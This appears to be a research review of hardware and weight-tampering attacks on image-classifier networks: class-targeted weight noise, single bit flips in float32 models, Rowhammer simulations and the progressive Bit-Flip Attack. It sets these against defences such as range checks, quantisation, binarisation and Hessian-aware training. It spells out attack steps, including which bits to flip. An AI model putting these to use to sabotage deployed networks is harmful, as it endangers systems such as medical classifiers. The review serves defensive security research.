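where rᵢ is the share of group i that the network still classifies correctly, n is the target group and t is the number of groups. The score rises when the target group fails and falls when the others do. They describe it as lying between 0 and 1, but with t + 1 in the denominator it can't exceed t/(t + 1), which is two-thirds for two classes. Dividing by t would give the full range.

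| Outcome with two classes | Target class | Other class | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Attack on class 0 | 2.7% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Attack on class 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Only the wrong class fails | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The attack on class 1 gets the highest possible score even though the network now gives every image the same answer. R also doesn't depend on how many weights the attacker changed or by how much, so picking the setting with the highest R doesn't favor small edits, which the paper argues are harder to detect.

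Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues appear to have used the same 2,000 images to rank the neurons, choose the best limits and report the results. The effects are so large that the network would probably misclassify new images of the target class too. The perfect score on the other class is less certain to hold, because the sample left out borderline images that the network had originally misclassified.

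### How large the changes are

Steps of 0.01 sound small, but 500 of them allow a weight to move by 5. The paper doesn't report how large the weights in this layer were. A common rule for setting starting weights, Glorot initialisation, gives an idea of the scale. For a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, it draws them from the range

±√(6 / (512 + 256)) ≈ ±0.088

Training changes these values, but most weights usually stay well below 1. Nine steps are enough to reverse the sign of any weight in the starting range, and 500 steps move a weight by more than 50 times the largest starting value. In the MNIST runs that Weng and colleagues measured, fault sneaking never moved a weight by more than 0.073. Differences between networks are usually too small to explain this gap.

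The total change can be just as extreme. Moving 14,400 weights by 5 each gives an L2 change of 5 × √14,400 = 600, while the whole layer would start with an L2 norm of about 18 under the Glorot rule. With changes this large, the step that selects the largest weights probably achieves little, because whether a weight started at 0.06 or 0.001 hardly matters once the attacker has added 5 to it.

Much smaller changes might have worked. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues found that the first steps had the most effect and that later ones eventually had none, as one would expect once the network gives nearly every image the same answer. But they varied only the number of weights, so they didn't find the smallest change that succeeds.

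The full attack realistically requires write access to the model file. In float32, the layer fills 128 pages of memory, so Rowhammer would give an attacker about 128 usable flips. Changing 14,400 weights takes at least 14,400 flips, and moving a weight by a set amount often takes several.

### The failed attacks on subgroups

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues also tried attacking only part of a class, which is a better test of the idea because the network has to fail on some cancers and still recognise others. They projected the 512 numbers for each image onto a two-dimensional plot, saw what might be clusters within each class, and tried to separate them with two standard clustering algorithms, K-means and DBSCAN. Neither algorithm produced a subgroup with influential weights of its own, and every attack on a subgroup scored below 0.5.

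That score is poor. The formula now covers three groups (the subgroup, the rest of its class and the other class), and an unattacked network already scores (1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the other two groups together lost more percentage points of accuracy than the targeted subgroup did.

Finer attacks may still be possible despite these failures. The clusters may not have been real, or grouping images by the distance between their features may be the wrong approach. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues suggest grouping them instead by which neurons they activate. Still, the assumption that similar images depend on weights of their own received no support at the one level where the experiment could have tested it properly.

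### What a defender can infer

The paper tests no defence, so defenders can only learn from the attack itself. This attacker would change weights from the class-specific list, and a defender who knows the grouping and the layer can compute the same list. Monitoring those weights would catch this version of the attack.

The list doesn't show that other weights are safe. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues didn't try the same noise on an equal number of randomly chosen weights, so the damage may come more from the size of the changes than from the choice of weights. They attacked only one layer. They also deliberately left out the weights attached to neurons that matter to both classes, which a saboteur who didn't care about stealth might attack first. Protecting only part of the layer saves little storage, because a copy of 14,400 weights takes about 58 kilobytes and a copy of the whole layer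 takes 512 kilobytes.

The altered weights also don't show which class the attack targeted. The attack on class 1 changed class 0's weights, so a defender who found those changes might wrongly assume that class 0 was failing. Testing the network on images with known diagnoses is more informative. Overall accuracy could still look tolerable, because a network that always outputs "no cancer" is right about 72% of the time at the dataset's proportions. But the attacked network misclassified all 1,000 cancer images in the sample, so testing it on just one of them would have exposed the attack.

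That simple test works less well against an attack on a few classes out of many. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi et al., 2023) describes one called Weight Surgery. It targets face recognition networks that turn each photograph into a list of numbers and treat two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close enough. By editing only the last layer, the attacker makes the network confuse two chosen people, or fail to match photographs of one chosen person. The edit is meant to leave other faces unaffected, so the operator would have to test the chosen people to notice it.

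In *WIP*, a working draft on detecting Weight Surgery, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) point out that a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, can reveal that the file changed but not which classes the attacker targeted. A hash also doesn't help when an untrusted supplier fine-tunes the last layer, because no earlier hash of the finished model exists. Their defence relies on the attack leaving all the earlier layers unchanged. It estimates whether two photographs show the same person, once from a late intermediate layer and once from the final layer, and raises an alarm if the two estimates disagree strongly. It needs only some photographs of known people for calibration, not a clean copy of the model. Across 1,000 attacked networks, it detected over 95% of the affected pairs at a target rate of one false alarm per 1,000 unaffected pairs.

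A similar check might work on the breast tissue network, where the 512 numbers from VGG16 reach the altered layer unchanged. The defender could train a second small classifier on those numbers, store it where the attacker can't write to it, and compare its answers with the network's. For this defense, knowing which layers an attack leaves alone is more useful than knowing which weights it changes. But both checks depend on those layers staying unaltered, and an attacker who knows about the checks has a reason to edit those layers too.

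## Single bit flips in full-precision networks

An attacker who can only disturb memory can flip only a few bits. In 2019, Hong and colleagues measured how much damage a single flipped bit can do to a float32 network. Earlier experiments had suggested that networks tolerate parameter errors well. In one experiment they cite, random errors in 2,600 of the 2.5 million parameters of a CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

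### Testing the bits one at a time

Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers, variants of six architectures trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They flipped bits individually, ran the damaged network on validation images and recorded the relative accuracy drop:

RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A parameter counts as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits gives a RAD above 0.1. For a network with 80% accuracy, that means a drop to below 72%.

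On the eight MNIST networks, the researchers tried every bit of every parameter, which took about 700,000 trials for the smallest. The same test on VGG16 for ImageNet would have taken about 942 days, so on the larger networks they used only a tenth of the validation images and tested fewer bits. For CIFAR-10 they flipped only exponent bits. For ImageNet they flipped only the top exponent bit, in 20,000 randomly chosen parameters, and averaged the results of five such samples. Skipping bits can only miss vulnerable parameters, so the estimates for large networks are probably a little low.

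| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Bits tested | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small baseline | 21,840 | all | 50.2% |
| MNIST | Baseline with PReLU | 21,843 | all | 99.2% |
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 61,706 | all | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 2.5 million | exponent | 47.3% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 138 million | top exponent | 42.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 26 million | top exponent | 47.8% |
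| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 27 million | top exponent | 40.8% |

Apart from the PReLU network, all 19 fall between 40% and 51%. Each also has at least one parameter that can make it lose over 90% of its accuracy, which leaves a ten-class network at about the level of guessing.

Hong (2020), in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, says his group's results differ from those of earlier experiments because the earlier work reported the mean effect of many errors, while his group looked for the worst effect of one. Averaging can't be the whole explanation. If 2,600 float32 parameters each suffer one flip at a random position, and 47% of parameters have a damaging top exponent bit, about 38 flips (2,600 × 0.47 ÷ 32) should do serious damage. The earlier experiment presumably used another number format or a milder kind of error.

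The 40 to 50% estimate doesn't hold for every network either. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, repeated the test on six other models, mostly small models for phones and embedded devices, and found shares from 9.6% to 65%.

### How one weight takes over the network

Suppose a hidden neuron has a weight of 0.1, and a flip in the top exponent bit turns it into 3.4 × 10³⁷. If the input to that weight is 2, the product is 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the neuron's other products, which might add up to 1 or 2, disappear in rounding. ReLU passes the value on unchanged. If the last layer multiplies it by 0.2 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and −0.3 for "bird", the cat logit becomes about 1.4 × 10³⁷ and is the largest whatever the photograph shows. With more layers in between, the value spreads to every neuron that receives it through a positive weight. It can also exceed the float32 limit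 and become infinity, after which some sums have no numerical result.

The network is unaffected only on images where the input to the altered weight is zero, since zero times a huge number is still zero.

The position of the flipped bit matters so much because exponent bits act as powers of powers. Numbering them from p = 0 for the lowest to p = 7 for the highest, a flip multiplies or divides the weight by 2 raised to the power 2ᵖ. *RangeGuard* (2026), a defence that limits how far memory errors can move a value, describes the same double-exponential growth in bfloat16. For a weight of 0.5:

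| Exponent bit (p) | Bit before | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (highest) | 0 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 6 | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 5 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0000076 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0 (lowest) | 0 | 1.0 |

Only flipping the top exponent bit produces a spike. No other flip can take a weight from below 2 in size to 2 or more, because a stored exponent that begins with 0 is at most 127. The three bits below the top one are already 1 for any weight between about 0.00003 and 2 in size, so flipping one of them moves the weight towards zero. Networks tolerate that well, which is why developers can prune them. Abumandour found that the top exponent bit was 0 in all but 13 of the 221,794 parameters of one network.

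In the five networks where Hong and colleagues counted directions, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1, including all 1,185,964 in the CIFAR-10 AlexNet. Flipping the sign bit does little damage because it leaves the weight's magnitude unchanged.

Close to half of the weights are vulnerable because a flip's effect depends on the weight's sign. After the first layer, a neuron's inputs usually come from ReLUs and can't be negative. A huge negative weight therefore gives a huge negative sum, which the neuron's own ReLU turns into zero, and the network loses one neuron for that input. A huge positive weight gives a huge positive sum, which the ReLU passes on. PReLU, a variant that multiplies negative sums by a learned slope instead of removing them, passes on both, and the vulnerable share rises from 50.2% to 99.2%.

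Negative weights are also vulnerable in the last layer, because no ReLU follows it, and in the first layer. Hong and colleagues suggest that a flip in the first layer acts like corruption of the image. Another possible reason is that developers often rescale pixel values so that some are negative, and a negative value times a huge negative weight is a huge positive number.

Making every layer twice as wide left the share of vulnerable parameters almost unchanged, so the number of dangerous bits grows with the network. Two common training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation, reduced the share by at most 6.3 percentage points. Both tend to produce smaller weights, but halving a weight only halves the value it takes after a bit flip, and half of 10³⁷ is just as damaging. The running means and variances that batch normalisation stores were resilient, probably because the layer divides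 by the square root of the variance, so a huge variance shrinks the output towards zero. InceptionV3's share was lower because the network includes extra classifiers that it uses only in training. Excluding their parameters raises the share from 40.8% to 46.5%.

### The simulated Rowhammer attacker

To estimate how often Rowhammer would hit such a bit, Hong and colleagues simulated attacks using a published database of the cells that flip in 12 memory setups. They had started on physical machines but decided that results from their own memory hardware would be hard to generalise.

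An attacker who knows the model and can choose which bit to flip is almost certain to succeed, since about half the weights are suitable targets. An attacker who can choose the bit but doesn't know the weights does best to flip the top exponent bit of any parameter, which works 42.1% of the time on VGG16. A blind attacker has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so the success rate drops to 42.1% ÷ 32, or about 1.3% per flip.

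Repeated flips improve the attacker's odds. If every flip lands in the weights, a 1.3% chance of success per flip becomes about 50% after 53 flips and 74% after 100. In the simulation, the blind attacker made up to 300 attempts per run against VGG16, with 25 runs on each memory setup. On average, the network lost more than 10% of its accuracy in 15.6 of the 25 runs, or 62%. The attack succeeded 24 times on the most susceptible memory and once on the least susceptible. That one success took a single flip and caused a relative loss of 99.92%, which left an accuracy of about 0.06%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Only six of the 300 runs across all setups crashed the program.

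The 62% is a share of runs, although Hong later described it as a share of bit-flip attempts. It also depends on the generous assumption that the flips land only in the memory of the program under attack. An attacker would have to arrange that first, and the simulation leaves out failures in doing so.

The precise attacker needed time to find a suitable memory cell. The median search covered 64 rows of memory and took about 13 seconds, at 0.2 seconds per row. On the worst memory, the search took about 16 minutes. These figures were the same for all five ImageNet networks because each has so many vulnerable weights that almost any usable cell matches one.

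An attacker with this precision can also do subtler damage. In the small MNIST baseline, Hong and colleagues found 209 parameters in which one flip made the network classify a chosen "6" as a "0" while reducing its overall accuracy by less than 5%. The attacker may not need the victim's weights, because companies often build a private classifier by copying the early layers of a public one and training only the rest. When Hong and colleagues did this for traffic signs and flowers, all the vulnerable parameters in the copied layers stayed vulnerable in the new network.

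### Bounding the activations

The first mitigation they examined doesn't repair the corrupted weight but limits its effect by bounding neuron outputs, which can be done in three ways. ReLU6 is a ReLU that never returns more than 6, so a neuron with a sum of 10³⁷ outputs 6. Tanh keeps every output between −1 and 1. The third method caps each layer's outputs at the largest value that layer produced on the validation images.

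| Network | Activation | Accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST baseline | ReLU | 98.1% | 50.2% |
| MNIST baseline | ReLU6, trained from scratch | 98.2% | 1.4% |
| MNIST baseline | tanh, trained from scratch | 97.3% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet AlexNet | ReLU6, no retraining | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet AlexNet | cap set per layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
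| ImageNet VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| ImageNet VGG16 | ReLU6, no retraining | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| ImageNet VGG16 | cap set per layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

Swapping ReLU6 into a finished ImageNet network is quick but lowers accuracy by 17 to 26 percentage points, which no operator would accept. The table shows no accuracy loss from the per-layer cap, but a cap set at the largest value seen on the validation images can't change the results on those images, so the table doesn't measure the loss on new ones. Abumandour warns that such limits can wrongly clip unusual inputs.

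Bounding activations doesn't protect the last layer, which has no activation function. In the MNIST baseline, that layer holds 510 parameters, and the tanh version had 507 vulnerable parameters in total, so most of the remaining risk is probably there. A second copy of those 510 parameters would take about two kilobytes. VGG16 is harder to fix because its last layer holds only about 3% of its parameters. At least nine of the remaining 12 percentage points of vulnerable parameters must therefore be in earlier layers, where a neuron stuck at its cap can evidently still do harm.

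Other groups developed the idea for accidental hardware faults. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) sets an excessive value to zero instead of the limit, so a corrupted neuron contributes nothing to the next layer. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) extends the limits to some of the operations that follow activation functions, because a fault that arises after the activation check would otherwise go uncorrected. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that setting every excessive value to the same limit discards the differences between them, and considers rescaling them instead.

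Abumandour checks the weights themselves. His program stores the smallest and largest parameters of the intact model, and when a weight falls outside that range, it resets the top exponent bit to 0. This restores the original weight exactly if that bit was the only one flipped.

| Network | Vulnerable without the check | Vulnerable with it |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEncoder | 65.0% | 0.59% |
| DS-CNN | 52.0% | 7.9% |
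| ResNet-8 | 48.7% | 2.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 32.4% | 0.09% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.0% | 0.11% |
| MobileNetV1 | 9.6% | 0.44% |

The check added 2.46% to the running time on average, and more for larger models. It is the better defence against this attack because it needs no retraining and also covers the last layer. Its design follows from knowing which bit does the damage. An attacker who knows about the check could tamper with the stored limits or use flips that stay within them. DS-CNN, the smallest of the six models, still has a fair number of such flips.

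### The case for quantisation

The other mitigation Hong and colleagues examined removes the exponent. They compared a float32 LeNet5 with an 8-bit version and a binarised one, in which nearly every weight is −1 or 1, and again tested every bit.

| LeNet5 version | Accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 99.2% | 30,686 (49.0%) |
| 8-bit | 99.0% | 0 |
| Binarised | 98.4% | 623 (1.0%) |

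The binarised network did worse than the 8-bit one even though its weights are simpler. One reason is that the method leaves the first layer at full precision. That layer has 150 weights, and Hong and colleagues found 150 vulnerable parameters in it.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, converted finished ImageNet networks to 8 bits without retraining and lost only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. This makes it a weak objection that the main drawback of low precision is training, which could take a week on a supercomputing cluster for a large model trained from scratch. They also compared 8-bit and float32 versions of ResNet-18, the larger network. 100 random flips barely harmed the 8-bit version, while one flip in the top exponent bit of a random weight broke the float32 version.

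Defenders concluded that quantisation protects a network against random flips. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) likewise says that random exponent flips are enough to attack a float model, without any search, whereas 8-bit weights resist random flips. Abumandour calls it "the conventional wisdom" that quantised models are harder to attack.

The evidence supported this under narrow conditions. Hong and colleagues' count of zero comes from one digit classifier with about 62,600 parameters, quantised in every layer. Many deployed 8-bit models keep biases and normalisation values at higher precision, which *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) exploits. The ResNet-18 result covers a much larger network, but only random flips.

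The test also measured each flip alone. A flip that removed 9% of the accuracy would have counted as harmless, so a few well-chosen flips together could still ruin a network with a count of zero. Rakin and colleagues had found such combinations in other 8-bit models with their search a few months earlier.

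## The Bit-Flip Attack on quantised networks

An 8-bit network can survive any single bit flip but still fail after a dozen. Rakin and colleagues showed this in 2019 with the Bit-Flip Attack, which chooses bits by a procedure called progressive bit search. The attacker is white-box but needs no training data, only a small batch of ordinary images (128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet). The images don't need labels because the attack treats the intact network's outputs as the correct answers.

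### Progressive bit search

Let B be the list of all the weight bits, B̂ the same list after the attack, x the batch of images and t the intact network's outputs on them. The attacker solves

maximise L(f(x; B̂), t) − L(f(x; B), t), subject to D(B̂, B) ≤ N

where D counts the positions at which the two lists differ and N is the budget. Nothing the attacker does changes the second loss, so the aim is simply to make the first one as large as possible.

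Nobody can try every set of 13 bits out of 93 million, so the search builds the set one bit at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every bit.
2. In one layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient in absolute value and flip it.
3. Run the images through the network, record the loss and restore the bit.
4. Do the same in every other layer.
5. Flip the candidate that gave the highest loss, this time without restoring it.
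6. Start again from step 1 on the damaged network, until accuracy falls to chance or the budget runs out.

A bit has only two values, so it has no gradient in the strict sense. The search gets one by treating the bits as ordinary numbers in the formula for an int8 weight with scale Δ:

w = Δ × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀)

The gradient for the top bit is then −128Δ times the gradient for the weight, and the gradient for the next bit is 64Δ times it, so the top bit always ranks first within a weight. The sign of a bit's gradient determines which value the attacker wants: 1 if the gradient is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the bit already has that value, the attacker leaves it alone. Read literally, the equations pick the bit before they check its direction, which would stall the search once every layer's top-ranked bit already had its harmful value. Checking the direction first,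 as the example below does, avoids this problem.

The search takes little computation. Each round computes the gradient once and runs one test per layer, so 13 rounds on a network of about 20 layers take roughly 300 passes over the batch. Testing every bit of the same network once would take 93 million passes.

### A run over two layers

Suppose a network tells cats from dogs with four int8 weights at a scale of 0.01. The first layer holds a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, and the second holds c = 0.60 and d = 0.30. For one cat photograph the inputs are 2 and 1, and the network computes

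score = c × ReLU(2a) + d × ReLU(b) = 0.60 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.72

A positive score means "cat". The loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which starts at 0.40.

| Round | Layer | Candidate | Weight after the flip | Score | Loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | top bit of a | −0.78 | 0.12 | 0.63 | no |
| 1 | 2 | top bit of c | −0.68 | −0.56 | 1.01 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | second-highest bit of a | 1.14 | −1.43 | 1.64 | yes |
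| 2 | 2 | top bit of d | −0.98 | −1.07 | 1.37 | no |

Based on the gradients in round 1, flipping the top bit of a, in layer 1, should lower the score by 1.54, against 1.28 for c. But a gradient describes only very small changes. Once a goes negative, the ReLU returns zero and the score stops falling, so the real drop is 0.60. The test in step 3 shows the error, and the attacker flips c instead.

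In round 2, the top bit of a still has the largest gradient, but flipping it would now help the network. Since c has become negative, the attacker wants a to be larger, and flipping the second-highest bit makes it larger. On the intact network, the same flip would have raised the score from 0.72 to 1.49, increasing the network's confidence in the right answer. A test that flips one bit at a time, like the one Hong and colleagues ran on their 8-bit LeNet5, would have counted this flip as harmless.

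### Results

| Network and test | Weight bits | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit, ImageNet | 93 million | 13, searched | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit, ImageNet | 93 million | 100, random | 69.8% | about 69.2% |
| ResNet-20, 8-bit, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 million | 10, searched | 92.3% | below 11% |
| ResNet-20, 4-bit, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 million | 7, searched | 91.9% | below 11% |

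All three searched attacks reduce the network's accuracy to about that of random guessing. The CIFAR-10 figures are medians of five runs, and the number of flips varied a good deal with the sample of images. Deeper networks took slightly more flips to break. ResNet-56 needed a median of 18 with 8-bit weights and 21 with 4-bit weights.

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 gave no consistent protection, because flipping the top bit changes a weight by half the range of values in either format. A 4-bit integer, for example, ranges from −8 to 7, and its top bit contributes −8.

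### Why a few chosen flips are enough

Most random flips do little damage, because only one in eight lands on a top bit, and even most top bits don't matter much. If 10,000 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits were dangerous, 100 random flips would have about a 1% chance of hitting one of them. Random errors also push the scores in different directions and partly cancel, whereas the attacker uses the search to choose flips that add to the damage from earlier ones.

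Early convolutional layers are a good place for those flips because a convolution uses each weight many times. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 432 weights, and the network applies each one at all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 image. One flip there can distort a whole channel, which is an input to every filter in the next layer. By contrast, a weight in the last layer is used once per image and changes one class's score.

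Early layers are often the weakest, but not always. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, repeated Hong and colleagues' single-flip test on float32 networks. In a LeNet, 65.7% of the convolutional parameters were vulnerable, compared with 47.8% in the fully connected layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the fully connected layers were more vulnerable, at 44.9% compared with 40.1% for the convolutional layers. If a defender guarded only the early layers, the attacker's search would move to the next most vulnerable layer.

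### Binarisation and clustering

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) proposed the first two defences against this attack in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*. According to the later attack paper *ZeBRA* (2021), they had noticed that the search tends to flip top bits that turn small weights into large ones. For instance, a weight of 0 becomes −128 steps.

Binarisation-aware training removes the large values. Every weight in a layer is either +m or −m, where m is the same for the whole layer, so each weight needs only one bit. Training keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, uses only their signs when it runs the network, and applies the updates to the copy. A bit flip can therefore only reverse the sign of one weight, which in a filter with 576 weights is one of 576 equally large values.

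Piecewise clustering is a milder version for networks that keep their 8-bit weights. Training minimises

ordinary loss + λ × (spread of the positive weights + spread of the negative weights)

in each layer, where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The weights gather in two clusters, one on each side of zero, and few remain near zero.

It isn't obvious why clustering should help, since flipping the top bit moves an int8 weight by 128 steps wherever it starts. The likely answer is that the jump becomes smaller compared with the other weights. The scale factor ties 127 steps to the largest weight in the layer, so a top-bit flip always moves a weight by about the size of the largest one. With invented but plausible numbers:

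| Layer | Typical weight | Largest weight | Change from a top-bit flip | Change ÷ typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Clustered 8-bit | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| Binary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |

He and colleagues report that the attack needed 19.3 times as many flips on a defended ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11 to bring CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11%. A later comparison is much less flattering. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RA-BNN*, set several defences side by side on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10:

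| Defence | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.71% | 20 | – |
| Piecewise clustering | 90.02% | 42 | 2.1 times |
| Network with 16 times the capacity | 93.7% | 49 | 2.5 times |
| Weight reconstruction | 88.79% | 79 | 4.0 times |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 | 4.5 times |
| RA-BNN | 90.18% | 2,519 | 126 times |

The two papers share several researchers but report different gains from binary weights on the same architecture, a factor of 4.5 in one and 19.3 in the other. Neither paper explains the difference. Part of it may come from the choice of run, because the RA-BNN experiments use the attacker's best of three runs. The lower figure is safer for a defender to plan around.

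Clustering lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and gave less protection than building a larger network. The larger network also improved accuracy, but it was 16 times the size. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reported a similar drop in accuracy from clustering, from 92.16% to 91.01%, and its attack still succeeded every time with a few more flips.

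Both defences require retraining or at least fine-tuning the network. Neither relies on secrecy, because the whole defence is in the weights and a white-box attacker computes gradients on the defended network itself. But the experiments ran the existing search on the new weights, which is a weaker test than an attack designed for binary networks.

*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) argues that binary weights are also effective against its own Rowhammer attack, because a binary network is so small. The attacker gets roughly one usable bit flip per page of memory, so a network that fills fewer pages allows fewer flips. An 8-bit ResNet-20 fills about 66 pages and fails after 20 flips. The binary version fills nine pages, which allows about nine of the 89 flips needed to make it fail.

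### Weight reconstruction

Li and colleagues proposed weight reconstruction in 2020. Before using the stored weights, the machine recomputes them so that the error from a flipped bit shrinks or spreads over neighbouring weights. This happens while the network is running, so it isn't strictly a training defence.

Spreading the error doesn't necessarily reduce it. If a flip moves one weight by 1.28 and the defence spreads this over eight weights, each moves by 0.16. If the eight inputs are equal, the neuron's sum still changes by the same amount. Spreading helps when the attacker has picked a weight with an unusually large input. Otherwise, the defence has to shrink the error as well.

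In the ResNet-20 comparison, reconstruction raised the number of flips needed from 20 to 79 but had the lowest accuracy of all the defences, 2.9 points below the undefended network. It also adds work every time the weights are loaded for use. Unlike binarisation, reconstruction makes the network compute with different weights from those in memory, so an attacker who doesn't know about this step will choose bits for the wrong network. *Don't Knock!* tested reconstruction against a backdoor attack and found that it helped when the attacker was unaware of it but failed when the attacker took it into account.

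### RA-BNN

In RA-BNN, short for "robust and accurate binary neural network", Rakin and colleagues binarise the weights of every layer, including the first and last, which other binary networks often leave at higher precision. They also restrict the activations, the values passed between layers, to +1 or −1, except for the inputs to the first and last layers.

Binarising activations as well as weights raised the number of flips needed to make ResNet-20 fail from 28 for an ordinary 8-bit network to 1,080, compared with 89 for binary weights alone. (This 8-bit baseline came from a different training run from the one that failed after 20 flips.) This is probably because a binary activation keeps only the sign of a neuron's sum, so a flipped weight affects later layers only if it changes that sign. Bounding activations, the mitigation that Hong and colleagues examined for float32, works similarly,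 but binary activations have the tightest possible bound.

The price is accuracy, which fell from 92.7% to 82.33%. To recover it, RA-BNN makes the layers wider during training. Each possible output channel j has a mask m_j, which is 0 or 1:

output of channel j = convolution(input, w_j × m_j)

A mask of 0 removes the channel. Training adjusts the masks together with the weights, using a smooth approximation of the 0-or-1 choice so that the masks have gradients. A channel joins the network when its mask first becomes 1. The set of channels settles after the early rounds, and training then fixes it and continues with the weights alone.

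| Network and test | Accuracy before | Flips | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.18% | 2,519 | 10.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 5,000 | 51.29% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 91.58% | 5,000 | 72.68% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 5,000 | 54.22% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 60.9% | 5,000 | 37.1% |

The wider ResNet-20 uses 90% as much memory as its 8-bit counterpart, so it loses most of the saving from binary weights. On ImageNet, accuracy before any attack is still 8.2 points below the 8-bit network's 69.1%, which is a large loss given that an attack may never happen.

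Rakin and colleagues stopped at 5,000 flips because an earlier Rowhammer experiment took about 95 hours to flip 91 bits on a protected system. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take seven months. They describe a network that survives this many flips as completely defended, which is generous for the ImageNet network, since it lost almost 24 points of accuracy.

The ResNet-20 is also easier to break than the 2,519 flips suggest. The same paper tested a targeted version of the search, which pushes every image into one class. This also leaves a ten-class network at about 10% accuracy, but it took only 226 flips, so a saboteur would use that version. The narrower binary network needed 529 targeted flips, so widening the layers made this attack easier. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that kept 51.29% accuracy after 5,000 untargeted flips fell to chance after 3,983 targeted ones.

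The ordinary search may do poorly because its gradients are unreliable here. The sign function that produces binary activations has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training uses a substitute gradient. By the end of training, the substitute is also zero for any input outside about ±0.14. If the attack ranks bits with the same substitute, it will score many bits that matter as zero. A search designed for binary networks might need fewer than 226 flips, but the paper doesn't test one. Still, 226 is well above the roughly 60 flips that Rowhammer could make in a network of this size at one flip per page.

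### Hessian-aware training

Pranto and colleagues leave the number format alone and try to make the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. For a small change δ to one weight,

loss after ≈ loss before + gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the gradient and h, the second derivative, measures how sharply the loss curves. Training has already brought the average gradient close to zero, so the curvature decides much of what a change does. With h = 2, a change of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss, and with h = 1 it adds half as much.

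For a whole network, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, with one row and one column per weight. It is far too large to compute, but there is a cheap estimate of its trace, the sum of its diagonal. Draw a list v of random +1s and −1s and compute vᵀHv, which takes two gradient computations and never needs the full table. For two weights with

H = [2 1; 1 3]

the list (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3. Their average is 5, which is the trace, 2 + 3. Pranto and colleagues add a multiple of such an estimate to the training loss. They use only the 50 largest curvatures, and they apply the penalty only when the curvature is higher than in earlier batches, because penalising it all the time made training unstable.

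With the defence in place, the Bit-Flip Attack needed 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce a ResNet-18 to 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and 29 instead of 11 for a ResNet-50. Pranto and colleagues call the defence's effect on accuracy negligible, although in their single-flip test the defended ResNet-50 scored 75.09%, compared with 76.13% for the original.

The larger drawback is the added training time. For a ResNet-18, one pass over the CIFAR-10 training set took 342 seconds instead of 36. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, fine-tuning an already trained model and penalising the curvature of only the last layer cut the extra time to 19%. Including the last four layers would have more than doubled the time per pass.

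Flatness helps less against float32 flips. The share of vulnerable parameters in the ResNet-50 fell from 43.4% to 36.6%, so an attacker who can choose the bit still has millions of targets. The formula above holds only near the trained weights, and a flip in the top exponent bit moves a weight far from its trained value. HERO, an older training method with guarantees against small, bounded changes, helped even less. In Pranto and colleagues' test on a small MNIST network, it lowered the vulnerable share from 48.3% to 47.0%, while their own method reached 38.8%.

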